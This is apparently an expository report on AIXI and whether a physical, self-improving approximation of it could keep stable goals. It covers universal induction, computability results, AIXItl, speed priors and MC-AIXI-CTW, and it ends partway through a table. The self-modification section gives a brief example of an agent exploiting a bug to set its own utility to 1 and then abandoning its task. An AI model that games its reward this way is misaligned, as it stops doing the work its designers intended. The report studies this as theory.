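# Building a physical, self-improving version of AIXI and keeping its goals stable

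## AIXI, self-improvement and what stability would mean

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning and planning agent, proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in 2000. The name joins "AI" to the Greek letter ξ (xi), his symbol for the agent's beliefs about its surroundings. An AIXI agent starts by assuming only that some computer program could generate its world. It learns from what it observes and picks the action with the highest expected reward over the rest of its life. The definition fits on one line, but no computer can carry it out exactly. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) calls AIXI "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm".

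Unlike AIXI, a physical machine based on it would have limited time and memory, would be part of the world it was trying to predict, and might find ways to alter its own program. Its designers would then want to know whether later versions still pursue the goal they gave the first one.

Computing power is only part of the difficulty, which is why it helps to start from an agent that nobody can build. Hutter (2003) observes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that unlimited computation would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature. The rules of chess are known, but nobody has specified the other two problems exactly. AIXI is a proposal for how to specify them.

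### Actions, percepts and rewards

The agent and its environment take turns in repeated cycles. In cycle $k$, the agent outputs an action $a_k$, such as a limb movement. The environment then returns a percept, consisting of an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a number $r_k$, the reward. Rewards can be rare. For example, a chess-playing agent might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment.

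The history is the record of all past actions and percepts. A policy is a rule that maps the history to the next action, and an environment is a rule, possibly random, that maps the history and the latest action to the next percept. Most of reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards) assumes that the current state of the world contains everything relevant about the past. Hutter drops that assumption, so the next percept may depend on something the agent did a thousand cycles ago. The agent aims to maximize its total reward up to a final cycle $m$, its lifetime. Other versions have no final cycle and give later rewards less weight.

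An agent that knew its environment could calculate the expected total reward of every policy and choose the best one. AIXI adds a way to act without that knowledge.

### Weighting hypotheses by program length

The addition comes from Ray Solomonoff, who published a general theory of prediction in 1964. Solomonoff's problem was the simpler one of guessing the next symbol in a sequence that the guesser cannot influence. His solution combines two old principles. One is Epicurus's, which *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives as the rule of keeping every theory that is consistent with the data. The other is Occam's razor, the preference for simpler theories. Solomonoff made both exact by treating a theory as a program for a universal Turing machine, that is, a computer able to run any program that one feeds it as a string of bits. The weight of a string $x$ is

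$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum runs over all programs $p$ that make the machine $U$ print something beginning with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of the program in bits. Each program contributes $2^{-\ell(p)}$, so each extra bit halves its contribution. This is the chance that fair coin flips spell out that program, so $M(x)$ is the chance that a random program prints a string starting with $x$. The probability that symbol $b$ follows $x$ is $M(xb)/M(x)$.

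This predictor is guaranteed to learn to predict any infinite sequence that a program can print. Let $K$ be the length in bits of the shortest such program (the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity). The predictor's error at each step is 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct next symbol. Hutter shows that the squares of these errors, summed over the whole sequence, come to at most $\frac{1}{2}\ln 2\cdot K$, which is less than 35 for a sequence with a 100-bit program. Because this sum is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero, so the predictor ends up almost certain of the correct symbol. A similar bound holds for random sequences whose probabilities a program can compute.

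To pass from prediction to action, Hutter lets the programs read the agent's actions as input. Each program now stands for an environment, and the weighted average of all of them is the universal mixture:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu}w_\nu\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

Here $\nu$ ranges over the environments in the class, and $e_{1:t}$ and $a_{1:t}$ are the percepts and actions of the first $t$ cycles. The weight $w_\nu$, typically $2^{-K(\nu)}$, is larger for environments with shorter programs. The double bar marks the actions as given, so the mixture assigns probabilities to the percepts that the world returns in response to the agent's actions, but not to the actions themselves.

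### The formula, term by term

Write $e_i$ for the percept of cycle $i$, that is, the observation $o_i$ together with the reward $r_i$. In its simplest version AIXI chooses its action in cycle $k$ by

$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Big(\sum_{i=k}^{m}r_i\Big)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs $q$ that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, would produce exactly the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$. The earlier percepts have already been observed, so a program that would have produced different ones contributes nothing. This elimination is the only learning in the formula. Noisy environments need no separate treatment, because each one is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic programs.

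The large bracket holds the total reward from the present cycle to the last, for one imagined future. Each $\sum$ to its left averages over the percepts that might come back in a given cycle, and each $\max$ picks the best action for that cycle. They alternate because the agent's choice in cycle $k+1$ can depend on the percept it receives in cycle $k$. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the best action rather than its value. Apart from the sets of possible actions and percepts, the user chooses only the lifetime $m$ and the universal machine $U$.

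For example, suppose only two programs are left, one of 3 bits and one of 5. Their weights are $2^{-3}=1/8$ and $2^{-5}=1/32$, which normalise to 0.8 and 0.2. Action A gives a reward of 0 in the first program's environment and 10 in the second's, while action B gives 1 in both. With one cycle to go, A has an expected reward of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2 and B has an expected reward of 1, so AIXI picks A, even though A will probably give no reward.

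The agent's next observation can change the weights completely, partly or not at all. In the fourth row of the table, a lamp lights up before the agent chooses. The lamp lights a quarter of the time in the first environment and always in the second. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.2 and 0.2, or one half each after normalising.

| What the agent observes | Weight of first environment | Weight of second environment | Expected reward of A | Expected reward of B |
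|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2 | 1 |
| A pays 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A pays 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| The lamp lights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| B pays 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2 | 1 |

B gives the same reward in both environments, so an agent that keeps taking B never finds out which one it is in. AIXI takes the value of finding out into account when it has more than one cycle ahead of it. If A's reward in the second environment were 4 instead of 10, A's expected reward in a single cycle would be 0.8, less than B's reward of 1. Over two cycles, the agent would still do better to try A first. If A gives 4, the agent takes A again, for a total of 8; if A gives 0, it switches to B, for a total of 1. The expected total is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.4, against 2 for taking B twice. The alternating sums and maxima produce this exploration without an extra rule, to the extent that the agent's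 weights make it look worthwhile.

### In what sense AIXI is optimal

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes AIXI as maximising expected total reward averaged over all computable environments, using the universal weights. AIXI is therefore the best agent on average, but not necessarily in any particular environment. Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same average into a numerical score of intelligence, on which AIXI ranks highest by construction.

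No agent could do well in every environment. Hutter gives the example of two environments in which the first action determines all later reward. In one, action 1 leads to reward forever and action 0 to none, and in the other the two are reversed. Whatever an agent does first, it gets no reward in one of them. Hutter therefore proved a weaker property, Pareto optimality, which means that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and strictly better in at least one. A specialized agent can still beat AIXI in some environments. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, since an agent with built-in knowledge of roads would do better on Earth.

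AIXI has a deeper weakness in the choice of $U$, because program lengths depend on the machine that runs the programs. This hardly matters for Solomonoff's predictor. Any universal machine can imitate any other using an interpreter of fixed length, so changing the machine changes the bound on errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that AIXI has no such guarantee.

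The two-environment example shows the problem. If we switch to a machine on which the second environment takes 10 bits to describe and the first still takes 3, the second environment's share falls from 0.2 to 1/129. With the original reward of 10, the expected reward of A in one cycle is then about 0.08. An agent with 14 or fewer cycles left takes B every time, learns nothing from it, and loses 9 points a cycle if the second environment is the real one. With 15 or more cycles left, trying A once raises the agent's expected total reward.

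A long lifetime does not protect AIXI from the worst choices of universal Turing machine. Leike and Hutter show this with a "dogmatic prior", which can be built for any computable policy π, even a bad one. The prior gives nearly all its weight to an environment that behaves just like the universal mixture as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. The ordinary mixture gets the remaining share of about ε, so every environment keeps some weight. While the agent follows π, the two make identical predictions, so no observation can shift weight from one to the other. If rewards run from 0 to 1, deviating has an expected value below ε, so AIXI follows π for as long as π's expected value is above ε. For example, if π guesses every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the others wrong, AIXI scores one third on a task where coin flips would score one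 half.

Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, but it is hard to find a principled way to exclude them. By the theory's measure, they are close to ordinary machines. When ε is 0.01, a program written for the ordinary machine needs at most 7 extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. An earlier attempt by Markus Müller to single out natural machines by the length of their interpreters failed. Judging a machine by its distance from a reference machine doesn't solve the problem, because one must still choose the reference machine.

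The same paper shows that every policy is Pareto optimal, including one that does nothing, so Pareto optimality cannot distinguish good policies from bad ones. For any policy and any rival, there is a computable environment that leads both to a point where they differ, then rewards the first policy forever and the rival never. AIXI does learn to estimate correctly how much reward its own policy will bring, but it may stay wrong about the actions it does not take. Deliberate exploration helps. Leike and Hutter cite an agent called BayesExp that, averaged over time, approaches the best achievable value whichever universal Turing machine defines its prior. To do so, however, BayesExp must take actions that it expects to be dangerous or to lose it a great deal of reward. The starting assumptions of any descendant of AIXI are therefore a design decision with lasting effects, and more data will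 correct them only where the data bear on actions that the agent would otherwise avoid.

### Learning and self-modification

AIXI's behaviour changes as it learns, but its decision rule stays the same. In the example, it chooses A first and switches to B after receiving a reward of 0. Both times, it weighs the programs that still fit its observations, computes the expected reward of each action, and chooses the action with the largest.

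*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes learning from self-modification by defining a policy to cover every possible history. An agent can therefore act differently after different experiences and still follow a single policy. The paper gives Q-learning and SARSA as examples. These standard algorithms estimate how good each action is in each situation and revise the estimates as rewards come in. The procedure for revising and using the estimates stays the same, so by this definition neither algorithm modifies itself.

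An agent can modify itself if its actions can change the rule it uses to choose later actions. Everitt and colleagues write such an action as a pair, $a_t=(\check a_t,\,p_{t+1})$, where the first part acts on the world and the second specifies the policy that will choose the next action. A policy is non-modifying if it always selects itself. In their other model, the second part specifies a new utility function, which scores histories and so expresses the agent's goal. Later versions of the agent then behave differently because they pursue the new score. For example, an agent that plays chess through a text interface discovers a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 whatever happens, after which it has no reason to play chess.

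The definition does not require intent or even skill. Everitt and colleagues include the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite helps. They also include a Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock, because the damage changes the policy the rover follows.

The line between self-modification and learning is partly a matter of description. If a small fixed program loads its instructions from a file that it can edit, it modifies itself if we count the file as part of the program, and merely learns if we count the file as memory. The distinction is still useful because it marks what an agent takes for granted when it plans. The AIXI formula treats every later choice as a $\max$ taken by the same maximiser, with the same machine and the same rewards. It has no symbol for the program that will run in the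 next cycle. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who acts on the game from outside and can't be rewritten by anything in it.

Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain and asks whether it would improve itself. He answers "Likely yes, since this helps to increase reward", but offers this as a conjecture about unexplored ground. The AIXI formula gives the conjecture little support, because an agent that already computes the exact maximum has no better way of thinking to acquire. Only approximations of AIXI have a motive to improve themselves. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* argues that real agents, which can only approximate the ideal equations, should be able to predict that more resources would bring them more utility, and that the improvements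 must be among the actions open to them.

Recursive self-improvement is repeated self-modification in which each version can also improve the method that produces later versions. An agent that installs a faster arithmetic routine has improved once, but an agent that improves its search for better routines also changes what it can find in the next round. Genewein and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any loop in which AI speeds up AI research, such as models writing better training data for the next generation. In such a loop, people may still decide which system replaces which, whereas a self-modifying agent applies its own rule. Genewein and colleagues say that growth could be hyperbolic, with a rate that rises as the system improves, or could taper off early, and they know of no historical precedent for estimating which will happen.

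### Four questions in one

Whether anyone could build a physical, self-improving AIXI and keep its goals stable depends first on computation. An agent is physically realisable if some finite machine, obeying the laws of physics, could carry out its decision rule soon enough to act on the result. This is a stricter requirement than computability, since a program that is certain to finish may still finish too late. Genewein and colleagues list limits that apply to any agent, including the energy a computer must use to erase information and the amount of information a bounded region can hold. AIXI is not even computable, so the practical question is how much of it one can give up and still have an agent worth building.

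A physical agent also has to represent itself. AIXI is a dualistic agent, meaning that the theory models it as separate from its environment and in contact with it only through actions and percepts. Any agent people build will be embedded, with its body, memory and computation among the things it reasons about. Orseau and Ring (2012) point out in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* that the environment can then alter the agent's memory. In addition, none of AIXI's hypotheses can contain AIXI itself, because they are all computable and AIXI is not. An embedded successor needs a class of hypotheses that can include the agent itself.

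An agent with a model of itself also needs an acceptance rule, a procedure that decides by proof or by test whether to adopt a proposed change. The rule has to accept useful changes, or the agent can't improve itself, and reject harmful ones, even though the harm may appear only much later. It also has to account for the new version judging the next change, so accepting a successor means relying on the successor's acceptance rule too.

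Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing*, describes goal stability as a system keeping its top-level goals as it changes. He also describes a looser aim, moderated goal evolution, which allows the goals themselves to change. This report calls a goal stable if later versions of the agent still act well by the first version's utility function. Preserving the text of that function is not enough, because a successor with an exact copy may serve it worse than its predecessor did if it predicts badly. A different text also does not prove that the goal is lost. Everitt and colleagues note that, in the ordinary setting without self-modification, any policy is optimal for some utility function, namely one that gives reward whenever the latest action agrees with the policy. Two agents can therefore behave identically while their programs contain different utility functions. Because the first utility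 function remains the standard, an agent that serves a badly chosen one through every rewrite still counts as stable.

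## How much of AIXI can be computed

The AIXI formula accounts for the observations an agent needs but not the computation. Hutter illustrates the difference with RSA, a cipher whose public key is the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who knows the primes can decrypt a message, and a very short program can find them by trying one divisor after another. AIXI therefore needs hardly any data to learn to read encrypted messages, but a computer running that program on a key of ordinary length would not finish in any useful time.

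A physical agent can only do a finite number of calculations, and no finite number is enough to implement AIXI exactly. An ordinary program can still get closer and closer to some incomputable quantities as it runs, but not to others.

### Levels of incomputability

The arithmetical hierarchy ranks yes-or-no questions by how often they switch between "there is" and "for every", where each phrase ranges over infinitely many cases. "Does this program halt within a million steps?" needs neither phrase, since we can run the program for a million steps and check. "Does this program ever halt?" needs "there is", because it means "Is there a step at which this program halts?" Running the program can confirm a yes but not a no, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program answers the question correctly in all cases. "Does this program print infinitely many symbols?" needs both phrases: for every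 number $n$, is there a step by which the program has printed $n$ symbols? Running the program for a finite time can't confirm either answer.

A question is limit-computable if some program can keep giving answers that eventually settle on the right one. Whether a program halts is limit-computable, because we can answer "no" while it runs and switch to "yes" if it halts. But no method can settle, for every program, whether it will output infinitely many symbols. If we answer "yes" after each new symbol and "no" during each pause, for example, we may keep switching forever.

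Leike and Hutter (2015) argue in *On the Computability of AIXI* that an ideal agent must be at least limit-computable to guide practical research, because ordinary computers cannot approximate anything higher in the hierarchy. The higher levels require a halting oracle, an imaginary device that always correctly determines whether a program halts.

### Where AIXI stands

AIXI is not computable, whichever universal machine defines it. Leike and Hutter prove this by contradiction. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's actions. Then there would be a computable environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent acts as AIXI would, and reward 1 in every cycle after the agent first does anything else. Because this environment is computable, it has some positive weight $w$ in the universal mixture. AIXI always follows its own policy, so it receives 0 in every cycle, and its expected reward, on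 a scale from 0 to 1, eventually falls below $w$. But the environment is consistent with every percept so far, so its weight is still at least $w$, and departing from the policy would give an expected reward of at least $w$. AIXI maximises expected reward, so it would have to depart from its own policy. This is a contradiction, so no program can compute AIXI's actions.

Ties between actions can move AIXI further up the hierarchy. When two actions have exactly the same expected reward, either is optimal. But a program that has only improving approximations of the two values can never establish that they are equal, and it may switch between the actions forever. An ε-optimal agent avoids this by estimating each value to within ε/2 and taking the action with the highest estimate. The agent can let ε shrink towards zero over time, so it loses little expected reward.

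The original definition of AIXI for an infinite lifetime counts rewards only in futures that never end, but some programs in the mixture stop producing percepts after a while. Suppose action α gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, while action β gives 0.01 and the environment continues forever without further reward. Under the original formula, the agent chooses β. The formula is also hard to compute, because whether a program goes on forever is the same kind of question as whether it prints infinitely many symbols. Leike and Hutter propose a recursive formula that counts each reward as it arrives, so the agent chooses α. Since rewards in their setting are never negative, the total can only grow as the agent looks further ahead, and a program can approximate it from below.

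| Agent | Exactly optimal | ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, infinite lifetime, original formula | Not limit-computable | Not limit-computable |
| AIXI, infinite lifetime, recursive formula | Not computable; limit-computable with a halting oracle | Limit-computable |
| AIXI, finite lifetime | Not computable; limit-computable with a halting oracle | Limit-computable |
| Agent that knows its environment, which never ends | Limit-computable | Computable |

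The results in the first row hold for some universal machines, but not necessarily for all. The proofs leave open whether the exact agents in the second and third rows are limit-computable without the oracle. A variant of AIXI built on reflective oracles, discussed in a later section, does better still.

The last row of the table shows that the incomputability comes from the universal mixture. An agent that knows its environment can stop planning at the point where all later rewards together are worth less than ε/2, so its planning ends, though it may take very long. Calculating the universal mixture never ends, because the mixture includes programs that may or may not ever produce their next percept.

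### Why convergence is not enough

A limit-computable, ε-optimal agent falls short of a design because it would not know when to stop computing and act. In the earlier example, programs of 3 and 5 bits remained, and action A had an expected reward of 2 against 1 for action B. Suppose that a third program, only 2 bits long, has run for a billion steps without yet reproducing the agent's history. If it never does, A is the right choice. If it does so on the next step, its weight of 1/4 exceeds the other two weights combined. If A gives a reward of 0 and B a reward of 1 in that program's environment, A's expected reward drops to 10/13, or about 0.77, and B is better. No general test can determine which case holds, yet the agent must eventually take an action that it cannot undo.

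There is also no general computable formula for how many steps to wait until the agent's answer is final. Leike and Hutter prove that on some universal machines even ε-optimal AIXI is not computable. If such a formula existed for those machines, a program could run for that many steps and stop, which would make the agent computable.

*Anytime Algorithms for Non-Ending Computations* (Calude and Desfontaines, 2015) examines how much can be done about this for the halting question itself. Calude and Desfontaines show that if a program halts, but not too quickly, its halting time has a description shorter than the number itself. Few large numbers have much shorter descriptions, so a program that has already run for a very long time can halt only at rare moments. This gives an algorithm that runs each program up to a cut-off time, but they also prove that the cut-off can't be made much earlier.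 Hutter says that convergence is extremely slow for AIXI and concludes that this kind of computability has no direct practical use.

Recent work has improved the mixture without removing this obstacle. Because some programs in the universal mixture stop producing output, its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. A mixture of only computable measures would not have this defect. These are rules whose probabilities always add up to 1 and which a program can calculate to any precision. However, no program can list all the programs that compute such measures and only those, and Hutter and Andrej Muchnik conjectured that a mixture of this kind was not limit-computable. In August 2026, Wyeth proved in *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures* that a limit-computable mixture of this kind exists.

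The algorithm, which Wyeth worked out with Aram Ebtekar and Hutter, turns every program into a measure. It reads the program's outputs as narrower and narrower intervals for the probability of each string. At each stage it checks that the new intervals lie inside the old ones and that the probabilities can still add up, then picks a measure that fits all the intervals accepted so far. If the program computes a measure, the intervals close in on that measure. If the program contradicts itself or gets stuck, the algorithm accepts only finitely many intervals, and the result is still a computable measure.

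Like Solomonoff's predictor, the new mixture predicts at least nearly as well as any computable predictor in the long run, which weakens the case for treating Solomonoff's as the only natural choice. Using such a mixture in AIXI would eliminate futures that end, and the original and recursive formulas would agree. However, the algorithm still cannot determine whether a program is stuck or about to output its next interval, so an agent using it would still be unable to determine when to act.

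### AIXItl: competing only with short, fast programs

Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, is designed to compete only with programs of at most $l$ bits that take at most $t$ steps per cycle, not to match AIXI. Hutter rejects the alternative of keeping the AIXI formula and leaving long or slow environments out of the mixture. Such an agent would still have to work through every possible sequence of actions and percepts up to its planning horizon, and Hutter can show only that it beats other agents that plan by the same brute force. He notes that a brute-force chess player with a reasonable amount of time is very poor.

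AIXItl searches through whole agents instead. Any program that reads the history and outputs an action is a candidate, and it may use whatever shortcuts it likes. The problem is how to tell which candidate is best, because the natural score, a program's expected future reward under the universal mixture, is incomputable. Hutter has each program output an estimate of its own score along with its action, and admits only programs that provably never overestimate. For a program $p$ with estimate $w_k^p$ in cycle $k$, the condition is

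$$w_k^p\le V_k^{p\xi}\quad\text{for every cycle } k \text{ and every history}$$

where $V_k^{p\xi}$ is the true score. The procedure then runs as follows.

1. Write out every string of $l_P$ bits and check whether it is a valid proof, in some fixed formal system, that a particular program meets the condition. Keep the programs that have such a proof.
2. Discard programs longer than $l$ bits.
3. Put a timer on each remaining program. If it gives no answer within $t$ steps, stop it, set its estimate for that cycle to 0 and assign it an arbitrary action.
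4. In each cycle, run all these programs on the actual history, including actions that other programs chose.
5. Take the action of the program with the highest estimate, receive the next percept and return to step 4.

Programs that meet the condition exist, because a program can approach the best achievable score from below. A program that runs this approximation for a fixed number of steps and then reports the result can never overestimate. Its estimates improve with more steps, and Hutter expects AIXItl to behave more and more like AIXI as $l$, $t$ and $l_P$ grow.

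AIXItl takes on the order of $2^l\cdot t$ steps per cycle, where $l$ is the maximum program length in bits and $t$ is the maximum number of steps each program may run per cycle. With $l$ = 100 and $t$ = 1,000,000, that is about 1.3 × 10³⁶ steps, or about 40 billion years on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second. A 100-bit program is shorter than 13 characters of ordinary text, which is too short for most useful programs. To finish each cycle in one second, the same machine could consider only programs of up to 39 bits.

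AIXItl must also search for proofs, but only once, before the first cycle. This search takes on the order of $l_P^2\cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps, and $l_P$ will usually be much larger than $l$, since a proof about a program has to include a description of the program. For proofs of 1,000 bits, that is about 10³⁰⁷ steps.

Hutter's optimality theorem covers every program within the limits $l$ and $t$ that has a proof of at most $l_P$ bits. After any history, AIXItl's estimate is at least as high as any such program's. Hutter's summary is roughly that if an AI problem has any computable solution, AIXItl is also a solution.

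The theorem compares estimates, however, not the rewards the agents later receive. Suppose three programs output estimates of 7, 5 and 3. AIXItl follows the first, even if the third program's true score is 9, because the proofs rule out only overestimates. A program may act well but be unable to justify a high estimate in the time allowed. Hutter doubts that complex programs can make good decisions without some form of justification, but he concedes that the justification may not translate into a bound on expected reward. For example, a neural network that plays Go well comes with no proof about its expected reward across all computable environments. Other programs may meet the condition even though no proof of this exists, or the shortest proof is longer than $l_P$.

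Switching between programs also causes trouble. A program can earn a high estimate by steering towards a situation that only it can handle, and AIXItl may then switch to another program. Hutter compares this to taking over someone else's chess game halfway through. He expects few problems when a task divides into separate episodes, such as a series of games. The score depends on the universal mixture, so AIXItl, like AIXI, is sensitive to the choice of universal machine.

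### Speed priors: charging for running time

Instead of cutting off slow programs at a fixed limit, one can give them less weight. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, proposed a computable alternative to Solomonoff's predictor on this principle. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, introduced a simpler variant and worked out what both versions can predict and how long they take to compute. Their variant divides each program's usual weight by its running time:

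$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

The sum runs over the programs $p$ that print the string $x$, and $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps each takes to do so. Doubling a program's running time costs it as much weight as adding one bit to its length. Schmidhuber's original has $2^{-2\ell(p)}$ in place of $2^{-\ell(p)}$, up to a constant factor, and so penalises length twice as heavily. The difference can reverse the order of two explanations of the same data:

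| Predictor | Program of 10 bits, 4,096 steps | Program of 15 bits, 16 steps | Heavier program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff | 2⁻¹⁰ | 2⁻¹⁵ | The shorter, by 32 to 1 |
| Schmidhuber | 2⁻³² | 2⁻³⁴ | The shorter, by 4 to 1 |
| Filan and colleagues | 2⁻²² | 2⁻¹⁹ | The faster, by 8 to 1 |

As the data grow, running times increase while program lengths stay the same. Both speed priors therefore eventually give a negligible share of the weight to programs that are much slower than the fastest program that explains the data.

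Both versions learn well when the source of the data can be computed quickly. If a program can print the sequence in polynomial time (the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length), the number of prediction errors grows only logarithmically with that length. This is slightly worse than Solomonoff's predictor, whose total error on such a sequence is finite. For random sources, Filan and colleagues prove a similar bound for their own version and leave the question open for Schmidhuber's.

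The bounds do not cover worlds that take a lot of computation to simulate. In discussing time limits on environments, Hutter mentions the chemistry of biological molecules and opponents who are complex strategists. An agent that used a speed prior in such a world would rely on approximations that take less computation.

Computing the priors is itself slow. In the worst case, the algorithm for Schmidhuber's version takes time exponential in the length of the data, and the one for the newer version takes doubly exponential time. No algorithm can approximate either prior closely in polynomial time. If one could, another program could use it to generate a sequence that always contradicts its predictions. That sequence would take only polynomial time to print, so the predictor would have to learn it, yet it would get every symbol wrong. AIXI is incomputable for much the same reason, since a predictor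 that learns everything in some class cannot belong to that class.

Schmidhuber's version does better on easy data. If the sequence takes polynomial time to print, predicting the next symbol also takes polynomial time. But the bound includes a factor of 4 for each bit of the program that generates the data. For a 100-bit program, the combined factor is about 10⁶⁰, far more than AIXItl's 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. In both designs, computation time grows exponentially with the length of the program the agent is searching for.

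A predictor needs less computation if the user limits in advance how complex and how slow the sources may be. Filan and colleagues describe a method of this kind that Vladimir Vovk published in 1989. The resulting predictor runs in polynomial time but learns only sources within the chosen limits. A speed prior doesn't require the user to choose limits, but it is only a predictor, and an agent built on one would still need more computation for planning.

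### Whether self-improvement could close the gap

An agent could start with a crude approximation of AIXI and improve it, but no amount of self-improvement would turn it into exact AIXI. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) considers agents that can revise everything about themselves, including their stored data, the tests they apply and the procedure that produces the revisions. If a program carries out the revisions, any decision procedure the agent arrives at that always gives an answer solves a problem that was already computable with the agent's original resources. This is because a single fixed program could simulate the agent together with all its revisions.

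Outside help raises this limit only if the help is uncomputable. An agent that can keep consulting an outside source of answers can solve whatever is computable from that source and its existing resources combined. A finite set of training data doesn't raise the limit, because a program could have contained it from the start. Lu's theorem concerns what is computable given unlimited time. Lu stresses that it doesn't limit practical improvement, and a revised agent may be enormously faster than the original.

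An agent may find the right answer without being able to tell that it has. In Lu's example, a learner asks a teacher about whole numbers and receives 0 or 1 in reply. The learner knows that the hidden rule adds some of the last three binary digits and gives 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. It asks about 3, 5 and 6, which are 011, 101 and 110 in binary, and receives 0, 1 and 1. The rule might add the last two digits, or it might report the first of the three. Both rules fit these replies, but they give different answers for the number 1. After asking about that number, the learner can prove that it no longer needs the teacher.

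It can do this because it knew what form the rule would take. Lu proves that no program can work out, for every family of candidate rules given as arbitrary programs, which questions would be enough to identify the correct rule, though a halting oracle could. A self-improving agent will therefore sometimes have to rely on a new procedure that it cannot certify.

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) shows that any predictor that can learn every sequence with a program of up to $n$ bits must itself be at least about $n$ bits long, even with unlimited time, memory and data. Here, a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making errors. The proof again uses a sequence that does the opposite of each prediction. The program for this sequence is the predictor plus a few instructions, so every short predictor fails on some sequence that has a short program.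 Predictors close to the minimum length exist. One stores the number of programs of up to $n$ bits that print infinite sequences, waits until that many programs have produced enough output, and predicts with one whose output matches the data.

An agent therefore cannot become much more general in this sense by rewriting itself in isolation, because its original program and the number of rewrites completely describe any later version. The extra complexity has to come from outside, for example from observations.

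Legg also shows that for any consistent and sufficiently strong formal system, there is a level of complexity beyond which no proof can show that a particular program learns to predict all sequences up to that level. If such proofs existed, a short program could search for one and print the predictor it described, but a predictor that general has no short description. For reasonable choices of formal system and machine, Legg puts the threshold at about 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text. He extends both results to reinforcement learners. An agent that required a proof this general before accepting a new version of itself would soon have to stop accepting new versions.

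These limits matter less to a physical agent than they may seem to, because the sequences that require complex predictors are extremely slow to compute. Legg shows that one simple predictor can learn every sequence whose $n$th symbol takes fewer than $2^n$ steps to produce once $n$ is large enough. AIXItl's program is short, so there must be simple sequences that it cannot learn, but computing a sequence built to defeat it requires simulating it, which takes at least as long as running AIXItl.

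The practical obstacle is therefore the time it takes to search for good programs, which self-improvement could reduce. Jürgen Schmidhuber has suggested AIXItl as a possible first program for the Gödel machine, which could then look for a faster one. Hutter suggests replacing blind enumeration with better theorem provers or genetic algorithms, which breed new programs from successful ones. He still expects that removing the factor $2^l$ without giving up universality will be very difficult.

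Levin search, which tries all programs in parallel and gives the shorter ones more time, offers some encouragement. Hutter (2000) notes in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* that it suffers from the same exponential factor, yet researchers have applied it successfully to a variety of problems. He advises giving the agent special-purpose algorithms from the start, especially for reducing the complexity of its inputs and outputs.

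## AIXI approximations that have been run

AIXItl searches through programs of every kind, so it takes impossibly long. The approximations of AIXI that researchers have run consider a much smaller class of environments and can therefore choose an action within seconds. The best known is MC-AIXI-CTW, which Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) presented in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation*. It replaces the two halves of the AIXI formula separately, using a data compression method instead of the universal mixture and random sampling of possible futures instead of the alternating sums and maxima. The agent is now of historical interest, but it shows what the formula looks like as a working program.

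### Predicting with context trees

MC-AIXI-CTW writes every action and percept as a string of bits and predicts the next percept one bit at a time. Its hypotheses are prediction suffix trees. Each tree uses the most recent bits, as far back as its branches reach, to give a probability that the next bit is 1. A very simple tree gives the same probability whatever came before. A larger one might give one probability after a 1, another after 10 and a third after 00.

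The agent averages over all trees $M$ up to a maximum depth $D$:

$$\Upsilon(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{M}2^{-\Gamma(M)}\,P_M(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

This mixture has the same form as AIXI's, but $\Gamma(M)$, the number of bits needed to describe the shape of the tree, replaces Kolmogorov complexity. Each tree learns its probabilities by counting. If a context has so far preceded $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, the tree assigns probability $(b+\frac12)/(a+b+1)$ to the next bit being 1.

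For example, suppose the depth limit is 1 and the agent has seen the bits 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, with the first bit used only as context. Only two trees are possible, and they start with equal weight.

| Tree | Probability it gave to the last four bits | Share of the weight now | Probability that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the previous bit | 3/128 | 1/7 | 1/2 |
| Uses the previous bit | 18/128 | 6/7 | 5/6 |

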